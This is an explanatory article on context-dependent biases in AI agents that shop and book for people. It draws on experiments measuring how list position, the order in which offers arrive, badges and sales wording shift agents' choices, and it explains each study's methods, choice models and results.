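# Context-dependent bias in AI agents that shop, book and choose for people

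## How an agent's judgement becomes a purchase or a booking

An AI agent is a large language model that can use tools to search the web, click through sites, fill in forms, send messages and pay. Technology companies now offer agents to the public for shopping, booking travel and general assistance, and these agents regularly have to pick one product or hotel out of many for a user. Context-dependent bias is a systematic shift in those picks caused by something that doesn't affect which option serves the user best, such as the order in which a website lists its rooms.

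In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s on the limits of human rationality and to later experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that people rely on rules of thumb and err in consistent directions. Cherep and colleagues found strong biases in AI agents too, even though software does not share the human limits of memory and attention. They point out that this matters because delegating a task assumes that the result will not depend on "superficial cues, arbitrary ordering, or irrelevant framing".

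In this field, the context is everything the model reads when it chooses: the request, the page, the alternatives and whatever the user has shared about themselves. Judgement is the step where the model decides which option is better, or whether an option is good enough.

### Five steps from request to payment

Suppose a user types "book me a hotel near the station" and leaves the rest to an agent. The agent runs in a loop. In the version that Cherep and colleagues built for their experiments, software gives the model the visible part of a web page as text. The model writes out some reasoning and picks one of nine actions, such as clicking, scrolling or filling in a field. The software carries out the action and adds the new page to the record of what the model has already seen. The loop stops when the agent puts a product in the cart or has taken ten actions. A hotel booking in a loop like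 this has five steps, and the model does much more of the work in some than in others.

The model first has to interpret the request, which is entirely a matter of judgement. "Near" could mean two minutes' walk or twenty, and the user gave no price, so the model has to fill the gaps with its own assumptions about a typical traveller. An October 2026 experiment by Search Engine Journal, a trade publication on search marketing, gives an idea of how much a model fills in. The publication gave three of Anthropic's Claude models saved lists of 20 products with bare requests such as "coffee beans", and ran each of six searches 50 times per model. Opus 5 described its choice as "safe" or "safest" in 222 of 300 picks. On a separate sunscreen search, it ruled out tints, powders or sticks in 17 of its 100 stated reasons, although the request had not mentioned them.

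Ordinary software does most of the searching. The model writes the query and decides where to send it. A search engine or booking site then ranks the options by its own rules and returns a list. The model cannot choose a hotel that the site leaves off that list.

When an agent inspects the options, software loads the pages and the model decides which listings to open, how far to scroll and when to stop. The facts come from the page, and the model may be unable to check them. In the Search Engine Journal test, Shopify's catalogue listed 447,221 reviews for one water bottle, while the shop's own page showed 6,537. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, picked that bottle 45 times out of 50 and cited the larger figure every time. It had no web access to check the figure, so the error came from its input rather than from how it compared the options.

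Comparing options also takes judgement. One hotel is four minutes from the station at £140, another is nine minutes away at £105, and a third has better reviews. The agent has no formula for how much a minute's walk is worth to this traveller. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop named ACES to isolate this step. The model sees one screen with eight products in two rows of four and buys one, with no other pages to read. Biases persisted when the model received a plain data list without images instead, so difficulty reading a screen cannot fully explain them.

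When an agent spends money, ordinary software takes over. In Muse, Meta's agent, a separate process must approve anything that goes out to the internet, and the payment service Link issues a card number that works for only one transaction, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*. These safeguards protect the user's card and stop unauthorised actions, but they do not check whether the agent picked the right hotel.

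### What agents on the market can do without asking

OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT, on 29 September 2026. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Dots gained a way to pay on 13 November. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase and says the first release is limited to Pro subscribers in the United States. On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks before, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

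Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026. The agent plans a task, searches sites and fills in forms by itself, then pauses before it buys anything or sends an email (Shivam, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI agent can book, buy, and browse for you*). The British version followed in November and can keep comparing gifts after the user closes the app. The user must still approve each purchase, even after connecting the store and saving a payment method (GeekRadar, 2026, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*).

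Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, announced Shop MCP on 13 October 2026. This connection lets other companies' agents search a catalogue of more than a billion products, build a cart and complete checkout. Searching requires no access key. The company that builds an agent writes that agent's instructions, which Search Engine Journal notes are private and differ from one agent to the next.

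Both dots and Muse can interpret, search, inspect and compare unattended, and they stop for a person before a payment, so nearly all the judgement happens before anyone looks. The stopping point may also shift. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits. Agents that can buy are widely available but do not yet buy very much. According to the same article, Muse has over 10 million users, but DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from agents, and Amazon has blocked Muse from its site.

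### Telling bias apart from noise, error and good sense

An agent that books a different hotel on Tuesday from the one it booked on Monday is not necessarily biased. The test for bias is one of invariance. Take two contexts, c and c′, that differ only in irrelevant ways. Then the following should hold:

P(choice | c) = P(choice | c′)

Irrelevant context means any feature that gives no information about which option serves the user best. If the same hotels appear in reverse order with the same prices and reviews, the agent should be as likely to pick each hotel as it was before.

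The formula compares probabilities because language models are partly random, so the same model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next. This variation favours no particular hotel, but it makes a single observation nearly useless as evidence of bias. If an agent picks hotel A over hotel B 60% of the time, whatever the order, two of its runs will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) without any bias. Researchers often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes when only irrelevant context changes. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the decision changes when the input stays the same. Researchers can instead compare choice shares over many runs. If hotel A wins 60 of 100 runs in one order and 57 of 100 in the other, chance easily explains the gap, whereas a fall from 60 to 25 shows bias.

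Allouah and colleagues separate the ingredients with a conditional logit, a standard model of choice in economics. It gives every option a score:

score = position + tags + a·ln(price) + b·rating + c·ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal + a random term

If Vⱼ is the score of option j without its last term, which is random, the model chooses option j with probability exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ), where the sum runs over all the options on the page. A sensible buyer would weigh price and rating. If order doesn't affect the choice, the position term is the same everywhere on the page. The experimenters shuffled the products at random, so a position term that differs between places shows that position itself affected the choice.

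Lack of skill is a separate failing from bias, and a test for it needs a question with a right answer. When Allouah and colleagues told models to stick to a budget, colour or brand, the newest models of the time made almost no mistakes. They did worse when no instruction pointed to the difference. With eight listings identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better one 28.7% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed it 15.1% of the time. Those models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction still holds, because an agent can pass every test of this kind and still favour the top of a list when the hotels are close and no answer is right. The two failings can also interact, since a bias towards the top row would make a model miss a slightly better listing in the bottom row.

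Some context should change an agent's choice. Cherep and colleagues gave their agents short user profiles, among them "The user is on a tight budget." Choosing a cheaper hotel is the correct response to that profile, and the invariance test does not apply because the user's budget is relevant to the choice. An agent that always booked the hotel first in the alphabet would be unaffected by list order, but it would be useless because a good agent must also respond to changes in the budget.

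It is sometimes unclear whether an agent's response to a cue is a bias. A "best seller" badge may reflect what many previous buyers knew, or the seller may simply have typed the words. In one experiment, Cherep and colleagues tested such badges alongside notices of free shipping, two-for-one offers and a no-returns rule. Those notices change what the buyer gets, so an agent is right to respond to them. List order can also be informative when a site ranks by quality. Experimenters assign badges and positions at random, which makes them uninformative within the experiment, but the model cannot detect this. A shift in choices therefore proves that the badge had an effect. Whether that effect is a bias depends on how reliable such badges are on the sites where the agent shops, and on whether the ratings and review counts shown to the model make the badge redundant. It also depends on the user.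 Another of the profiles describes someone who highly values expert recommendations, and for that person an expert's endorsement is relevant by definition.

List order in a shuffled list is the cleaner case, which is one reason why researchers so often start with it.

### Why acting raises the stakes

The same comparison can lead to a biased recommendation or a biased booking, depending on how much the user must do before money is spent. In the Instant Checkout feature that OpenAI announced in September 2025, the shopper saw product results in the chat, tapped "Buy" on one and confirmed the order. Some uses of the newer agents still leave the choice to the user. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* describes how a dot can browse delivery services, estimate the full cost of several dinner options and send the user the comparison. An odd ranking does limited harm here because the user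 sees the alternatives before deciding.

When an agent also makes the purchase, its user has much less to look at. Before a ChatGPT Wallet payment, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total cost and the card, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*. These details are enough to catch a wrong date or a shocking price, but they don't include the hotels the agent rejected, so the user's approval does little to prevent a second-best booking.

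Some of those purchases, such as non-refundable hotel rooms, are also hard to undo. Even when a purchase can be returned, as with Link's return guarantee on eligible Muse purchases, the buyer first has to notice that something went wrong. A traveller in a decent hotel has no reason to suspect that a nearer and cheaper one was available.

Finally, the quirks of people who book for themselves partly cancel out, but an agent's users all share the quirks of its model. In six product searches run by Search Engine Journal, each model's most frequent pick made up, on average, 94% of the picks by Claude Sonnet 5, 89% by Opus 5 and 67% by Haiku 4.5. The three models did not all share the same top pick in any of the six searches. These were bare requests with no user history, so agents that know their users should spread their choices more widely. But when users say little about what they want, the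 model behind the agent partly determines which shop gets the order.

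## List position and order of arrival

An agent has position bias if it favours or avoids an option because of where the option appears in a shop or booking site's list. An agent can also be biased by the order in which offers from different sellers arrive. Researchers have found both effects, but they disagree about how much list position still matters. The effect of arriving first was very large in every model that Microsoft researchers tested.

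### The ACES experiment

The most detailed measurements of position bias in shopping come from ACES, a mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built. It uses eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories: fitness watches, iPhone covers, mousepads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines. It shows one category at a time in a grid of two rows and four columns, and the model chooses from a screenshot.

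In the standard prompt, the model is a personal shopping assistant for someone with no particular requirements and has to choose a product that would suit a typical person. It must examine the entire screenshot and explain how each product did on its main criteria before buying. A careless prompt is therefore unlikely to explain a large position effect, because the models had clear instructions to consider all eight products.

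The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category, or 4,000 in total, and arranged the eight products at random in each version. They also randomly varied prices, ratings and review counts, by amounts large enough to affect a choice but small enough to keep the products broadly comparable. Three tags were also assigned at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a notice that only one to five units remained. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and analysed between 3,756 and 3,953 choices from each.

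Allouah and colleagues fitted the conditional logit introduced above to these choices so that they could separate the effect of position from the effects of price, rating and tags.

The position part of the score has one number for the top row and one for each of the first three columns. The bottom row and the fourth column are the baseline, so the bottom-right slot gets zero points for position and the other slots gain or lose points relative to it. Each tag adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Price enters as a logarithm, so a 10% increase has the same effect for a tube of toothpaste as for a washing machine. The review count also enters as a logarithm, so going from 100 reviews to 200 has the same effect as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The rating enters directly, in stars.

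Each product also has its own constant, which captures everything that stays the same from page to page, such as the brand and the picture. Without it, a popular brand that landed in the top row more often than its rivals by chance could make the top row look better than it is. The last term is random and covers whatever the other terms miss. The researchers assume that it follows a type I extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because this produces the simple exponential formula for the choice probabilities.

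### Which slots each model favoured

For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row is worth 1.224 points. The first, second and third columns are worth −0.297, 0.557 and 0.416. Suppose that all eight products are identical. Their tags, prices, ratings, reviews and appeal then cancel out of the formula, and only position remains. The bottom-right slot scores 0, and exp(0) = 1. The second slot in the top row scores 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781, and exp(1.781) is about 5.94. The same calculation for all eight slots gives a total of 22.02, so the probabilities are:

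bottom row, fourth column: 1 / 22.02 = 4.5%

top row, second column: 5.94 / 22.02 = 27%

A model without position bias would choose each slot 12.5% of the time. The published coefficients give the following shares for the three models:

| Slot | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
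| Top row, column 3 | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3.4% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 7.9% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 6.9% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

These shares are estimates from the fitted formula, which assumes that moving up a row helps equally in every column. Chance does not plausibly explain the pattern, because Claude's top-row coefficient is about 27 times its standard error and Gemini's, the smallest of the three, is about eight times its own.

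All three models favour the top row, but their column preferences differ. GPT-4.1 strongly prefers the left edge, and even its bottom-left slot does slightly better than the other three top-row slots. Gemini 2.5 Flash leans towards the right and is least affected by the row. Claude Sonnet 4 prefers the two middle columns. A seller in the top-left slot would therefore get three times an even share of GPT-4.1's purchases, but slightly less than an even share of Claude's. If a shop's visitors use different agents, no single slot is best for all of them.

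The coefficients also imply that a product moved from the bottom row to the top could cost about twice as much and remain equally attractive to Claude. Claude's price coefficient is −1.623, and exp(1.224/1.623) is about 2.1. The result is similar for GPT-4.1, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash the move is worth a price increase of only about 17%. The doubling is a rough guide at best, because it probably goes beyond the price changes that the researchers tested. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, valuing the first slot at no more than 3.2% for price-sensitive models.

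A comparison with ratings is closer to what shoppers see on a real page. Two listings in the same column might be identical except that one is in the top row with a rating of 4.4 and the other is in the bottom row with 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4's rating coefficient is 4.913, so the better rating adds 0.98 points, less than the 1.224 points for the top row. According to the formula, Claude would choose the lower-rated product 56% of the time. GPT-4.1 gives ratings more weight and would choose the higher-rated one about 65% of the time. Position bias can therefore leave the user with the lower-rated product, at least with the 2025 version of Claude.

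Position effects persisted in the test without images, where the models read a ranked list in JSON, a plain-text data format. In the sample that Allouah and colleagues show on their poster, each entry has a number, title, price, rating, review count and a true or false value for each tag. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Claude had not favoured the first slot on the web page, so the favoured position depended on the format as well as the model. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effect in either format.

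These coefficients come from the October 2025 version of the paper, and all three models are now old. A model's preferences can also change quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row.

Allouah and colleagues have since tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and position effects again differed between models. *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, a summary of the newer results on the marketing site Agile Brand Guide, reports that GPT-5.1 least favoured the slot that GPT-4.1 had favoured most. It also reports that the newer models almost never failed simple tests in which one product was plainly cheaper or better rated. If this second-hand account is right, the example with the 4.4 and 4.6 ratings may not hold for the newer models.

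Position has the most influence when the options are close. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) examines how agents choose between software tools from short listings, and found that order mattered most when the listings gave no other reason to prefer one tool. With two neutral listings, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude picked it in 21%.

*A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* includes an example with a clearer trade-off between a cheaper three-star hotel and a more expensive four-star one. GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three other models chose the cheaper hotel whichever was listed first. One pair of hotels is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the idea that agents often use position to break ties. When the options are truly tied, this does little harm to the user, but a seller in the less favored position can lose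 most of its sales.

### Inspecting a listing and choosing it

The ACES models saw every product at once, but on most real sites an agent must first decide which listings to open. Position can therefore affect a sale twice, first when the agent decides what to inspect and again when it chooses among the listings it has inspected:

P(bought) = P(inspected) × P(chosen, given that it was inspected)

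Suppose an agent opens a hotel's listing in 40% of sessions and books the hotel in a quarter of those, so the hotel gets a booking in 10% of sessions. If a lower rank halves the chance that the agent opens the listing, and nothing else changes, the hotel gets a booking in only 5% of sessions. This can happen even if the agent is unbiased when it compares the hotels it has opened. Improving that comparison would not help a hotel whose listing the agent never opened.

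*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) separates the two stages. Wadi and Ma ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. They also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

The agents searched more widely than people do. Both people and agents were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but rank had a smaller effect on the agents. Unlike the human shoppers, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, so they were more likely to inspect the last hotel on a list than one halfway down. This resembles a known weakness called "lost in the middle", in which language models make less use of information in the middle of a long text than of information at either end.

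Position affected the agents' purchases mainly at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. Wadi and Ma suggest that once people delegate the search to an agent, the information a listing displays, such as its price or rating, may matter more than its rank.

By contrast, the ACES results show large position effects that persisted when the format and instructions changed. The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Wadi and Ma test whether rank affects agents less than people, while Allouah and colleagues have no human group and measure how far a model departs from treating all positions equally. An agent could be less sensitive to rank than a person and still be far from neutral.

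The difference in inspection cannot explain the rest of the conflict, because the ACES models had no listings to open, so all of their bias arose when they chose. Reasoning effort is a more promising explanation. Wadi and Ma found that position affected the choice mainly at low effort, and GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning mode, so its strong preference for the left edge is roughly what one would expect from their results. The tasks also differed. The ACES prompt described a shopper with no stated preferences, which left more room for position to affect the choice.

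Wadi and Ma's results probably apply better to recent agents that reason at length, and ACES's results to agents that answer quickly. But more reasoning does not always remove the effect of order. In a test that LechMazur (2026) posted in April, models compared pairs of very similar stories in both orders. For one pair, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort chose whichever story came first. Even the most consistent model changed its decision in 20% of cases when the order was reversed, although some of those changes may have been ordinary variation between runs. The task was not shopping, and the stories in each pair were close to tied, which is when position can affect a choice most.

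Reasoning effort is partly a business decision, because longer reasoning takes more time and computing power. A company that lowers reasoning effort to save money could make its agent more sensitive to list order without changing the model or the page. Researchers who measure position bias therefore need to report the effort setting along with the model's name.

### Taking the first offer

An agent that asks several businesses for offers also has to decide when to stop waiting. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, simulated a market in which assistant agents bought for customers and service agents sold for businesses. The researchers invented the customers and businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and building contractors in the other. The larger version of each market had 100 customers and 300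 businesses.

One invented customer wants a crispy flautas plate from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant agent searches a directory and receives the names and descriptions of possible restaurants. It then messages them to ask about the menu, prices and seating. A restaurant's agent can reply with text or with an order proposal that lists the items, quantities and prices. The assistant pays for one of the proposals to complete the purchase. It starts without information on which restaurants meet the request or what they charge, so it has good reason to ask more than one.

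The researchers score each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. If a flautas plate costs $11 on average, a complete order is worth $22 to the customer, and buying it for $10 gives a utility of $12. Buying the same plate for $10 at a restaurant without the live music the customer requested gives −$10, because fit is 0 and the customer still pays. The formula has no penalty for waiting, so to get the best score, an assistant should compare offers before it pays.

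Bansal and colleagues first tested list position by placing three identical businesses in different orders in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third business in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches, against 33.3% for an even split. The larger models' near-even choices are another reason for caution about ACES, which found strong position effects in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the marketplace search listed only three businesses, and the agents could talk to them before buying.

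The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. Assistants accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. The second and third proposals were often chosen only 0% to 7% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first. The advantage was smallest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. It accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

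These results are compatible because the two tests involve different decisions. Search results arrive together, so the model can compare them all at once. Proposals arrive over time, so the agent can pay now or wait for offers it has not yet seen. Bansal and colleagues think the agents accept the first offer that seems good enough without really comparing the alternatives. If so, a model that compares options fairly when it sees them all could still do badly with proposals, because it accepts one before the rest arrive.

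List position can also affect sales indirectly, through the order in which businesses reply. An agent that contacts businesses in the order of the search results gives the first ones a head start in replying. A model could therefore show no preference among identical listings and still give more sales to businesses near the top. The experiment with identical businesses does not measure how much this happens in a large market.

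Accepting the first offer does little harm when all the likely offers are good. When Bansal and colleagues gave assistants the three best-matching businesses for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and their performance also fell as the number of search results grew. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

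The first-proposal bias may explain part of that decline, as Bansal and colleagues hypothesize. A longer list contains more businesses that do not fit the request, so an early proposal is more likely to be a poor one. Other causes are possible, including the extra text that the agent has to handle. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in their tests, so its 44% drop may overstate the problem for an agent that reasons for longer. GPT-4o accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions, yet it lost the least from a longer list, so the bias alone cannot account for the differences between models.

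If buyers' agents behaved this way in real markets, sellers would have a strong reason to compete on speed. Suppose a customer needs a plumber next week, and one plumber's agent quotes £80 after two seconds while another's quotes £60 after five. An assistant that takes the first acceptable quote will hire the first plumber, even though the three-second difference doesn't matter to the customer. The second plumber could cut the price to £50 and still lose the job, but would win it by replying in one second at £60.

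A fast seller would also have less reason to offer a good price, because if the assistant does not wait for a competitor, the seller can charge as much as the assistant will accept. Sellers who take time to check a customer's requirements could lose sales to rivals who send a rough offer straight away. Bansal and colleagues did not observe such a race, because their simulated businesses did not learn from earlier sales. The prediction is based on the size of the reward for replying first. It applies most directly to markets where an agent collects separate quotes, such as building work, and much less to a shop that returns all its products in a single list.

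## Badges, endorsements and sales wording

A listing on a shopping site combines facts that a buyer needs, such as the price, with text written to sell the product. The seller writes the title and description and can add claims such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers". The site adds its own labels, such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". The model receives all of this as one input and has to weigh each claim against the price and the rating.

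Short claims and badges like these, known as cues, can greatly shift agents' choices. As with the "best seller" badge discussed earlier, a shift alone does not prove an agent wrong, because the cue may be informative. To get around this problem, researchers can attach a cue to a product they know is worse, so that following the cue is an error. They can also measure how much more an agent will pay for a product with the cue, then ask whether the cue could be worth that much.

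### Ten sales lines, 17 models and 30 people

Cherep and colleagues measured how far cues shift agents' choices and compared the effect with that in people. Their software, ABxLab, edits a web page just before the agent reads it. The agent starts with two product pages open in separate tabs and has to put the better product in the cart. ABxLab either inserts one sentence under the title of one product or leaves both pages unchanged. The researchers used 50 product pairs, ten sentences and three conditions (no cue, a cue on the first product, a cue on the second), which makes 1,500 versions of the task. They ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models.

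The sentences cover five kinds of sales wording, with two examples of each:

- authority: a recommendation from leading experts, or a top pick by Wirecutter, a product review site
- popularity: "This product is a best seller!", or a claim of more than 50,000 customers
- scarcity: an offer that ends within the hour, or a limited edition
- incentives: free shipping, or "Buy 1 Get 1 Free"
- discouragement: a newer version is available, or the product cannot be returned

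The researchers counted a discouraging sentence on one product as a cue in favour of the other.

Both products in a pair come from the same category. In the basic version, their ratings differ by at most 10 points out of 100 and the more expensive one costs at most 50% more. In a second version the ratings are equal, and in a third the software makes the prices equal too. Thirty people also made 50 choices each in the basic version only.

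The table gives effects in percentage points. An effect of 20 means that, all else equal, the agent picks the product with the feature about 60% of the time and its rival about 40%. The first four columns of figures come from the basic version.

| | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Cue | Cue, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |
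| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The human effects are small, and only the response to cues is statistically distinguishable from zero. The other human figures are rough because there were only 30 participants.

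Most models responded much more strongly than people did to ratings and prices. Preferring the higher-rated product is sensible, but the size of the difference had little effect on the agents' choices. Once a product was clearly cheaper than its rival, a further price cut gained it few extra sales. Many of the models behaved almost as if they followed a rule of choosing the better-rated product or, if the ratings were equal, the cheaper one. Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the lower price rose from 30.2 points to 93.2 when the ratings were equal.

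When an agent chooses by ratings and prices, cues affect its choice mainly when ratings and prices do not settle it. In the basic version of the test, OpenAI's o3 usually chose the better-rated product, and cues shifted its choices by only 7.7 points, less than they shifted people's. When ratings and prices were equal, cues shifted o3's choices by 48.4 points.

In the basic version, nine of the 17 models had a smaller cue effect than the human group. Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured is therefore too strong for cues. Some agents, such as Claude Sonnet 4, responded about three to four times as much as people. But nobody knows how people would have responded if ratings and prices had been equal. They too might have relied on the only visible difference.

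Order also had a larger effect when the products were closely matched. Four models had a statistically significant order effect in the basic version, compared with 13 when ratings were equal, and 12 of those 13 preferred the product they viewed second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lean towards the second product grew from 2.0 points in the basic version to 47.4 when ratings and prices were equal. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the second product here, although all three favoured the top row in ACES. The layout may explain the reversal, though the experiment did not test this. An agent that switches between tabs sees one page at a time and relies on its notes for the other, so the second product may still be on screen when it decides.

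When ratings and prices were equal, each of the ten sentences tested shifted the average choice. The Wirecutter line had the largest effect in every version, followed by the offer of a free second item and then the best-seller claim.

The offer of a free second item helps show whether agents respond to an offer's value or its wording, because a household will eat a second box of cookies but few shoppers need a second video projector. With equal ratings and prices, the offer added 58.0 points for consumables and 49.0 for durable goods. The effect was larger for consumables, as expected if agents respond to value, but the difference is small, so much of the response probably came from the promotional wording.

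All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the individual figures are weak evidence about agents now on sale. Newer experiments are more informative about whether cues still matter most when products are closely matched.

### The site's badges and the seller's description

Choosing between two products in separate tabs is unusually simple. Allouah and colleagues used a fuller page, the eight-product ACES shop, and assigned badges at random to estimate how each one affected sales.

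The "Overall Pick" badge, which presents a product as the site's own recommendation, had a large effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, it adds 1.060 points to a product's score in the choice formula, which multiplies the odds of choosing that product by exp(1.060), or about 2.89. If the model would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, the badge would raise that share to 24.3%. The same product would rise from 10% to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and to 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

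A "Sponsored" label had a much smaller effect, in the opposite direction. It would lower a 10% share to 8.9% with Claude, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini. Advertising can still be worth buying, because the seller is also paying for a better place on the page. For Claude, the label takes away 0.135 points, about a ninth of what a product gains by moving from the bottom row to the top. A notice that only a few units remained had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and reduced sales somewhat with Gemini.

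With effects this large, a site that gave "Overall Pick" to its most profitable products could redirect many sales without changing a price. An agent usually can't see how a site awards its badges.

Sellers can also try to increase sales by rewording a product's description. Allouah and colleagues tested how much this could help when the shopper is an AI model. They first recorded how often the model bought each product over 200 trials, then picked one product at random from those bought at least once. They gave a second model a screenshot of the shop, the product's features and every competitor's market share, and told it to rewrite the product's description without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They then put the new description on the page and repeated the 200 trials.

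The new description raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But in three quarters of the combinations of product category and model, it made no statistically significant difference. In the other quarter, the gains were large, including 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini.

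Some of these gains may come from better information, since a buyer who learns of a useful feature that the old description left out should be more willing to buy. The experiment cannot separate this effect from a response to more persuasive prose. It does show that a seller can test rewrites cheaply, keep the few that work, and gain sales without improving the product or cutting its price. If every seller did this, some of the gains would presumably cancel out.

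### Putting a price on a cue

The share of trials in which a model chooses a product with a cue, such as a badge, shows whether the model prefers that product, but it is a poor measure of the cue's strength. Once the model chooses the product in nearly every trial, a stronger cue can hardly raise that share. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, by Felix Buecheler, Gerardo Berbeglia and Mingyu Guo, instead measures a cue's strength by raising the product's price until the model stops preferring it.

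The researchers take two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and neutral descriptions of similar length. They add a one-sentence cue to one description and ask the model which product it would recommend. They then repeat the question with the cued product priced 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26% higher than the other. The trials are counterbalanced, so at every price each product carries the cue equally often and appears first equally often. The researchers test each cue on six product pairs at eight price levels, with 24 repetitions of each combination, for a total of 1,152 trials per cue. The whole audit has 113,472 trials.

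The price-equivalent is the premium at which the cued product's share falls to one half:

PE = inf{g : S(g) ≤ 1/2}

Here g is the price premium and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the cued product at that premium. The symbol "inf" (infimum) means the smallest premium that brings the share down to 50% or less. Because the researchers test only eight premiums, they draw a straight line between the two nearest results. If the share were 55% at a 12% premium and 25% at an 18% premium, the line would cross 50% at a 13% premium.

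Two kinds of result fall outside the scale. If the model still prefers the cued product at a 26% premium, the researchers know only that the price-equivalent is above 26%. If the model avoids the cued product when prices are equal, the price-equivalent is zero or less.

The main results come from GPT-4o and headphones:

| Sentence added to one product | Share at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
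| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| A note that the housing has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
| A best-selling model, with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| The number one best-seller, with over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% |

At equal prices, the note about a serial number and an expert endorsement have similar choice shares, but the note stops working once the product costs 2% more, while the endorsement keeps working up to a premium of almost 20%. Six cue conditions won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, and their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Choice shares and price-equivalents can also rank cues differently. A sentence about how many buyers keep the product won 72% of equal-price trials against a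 matching sentence about returns, but its price-equivalent was 22.3%, higher than for any of those six.

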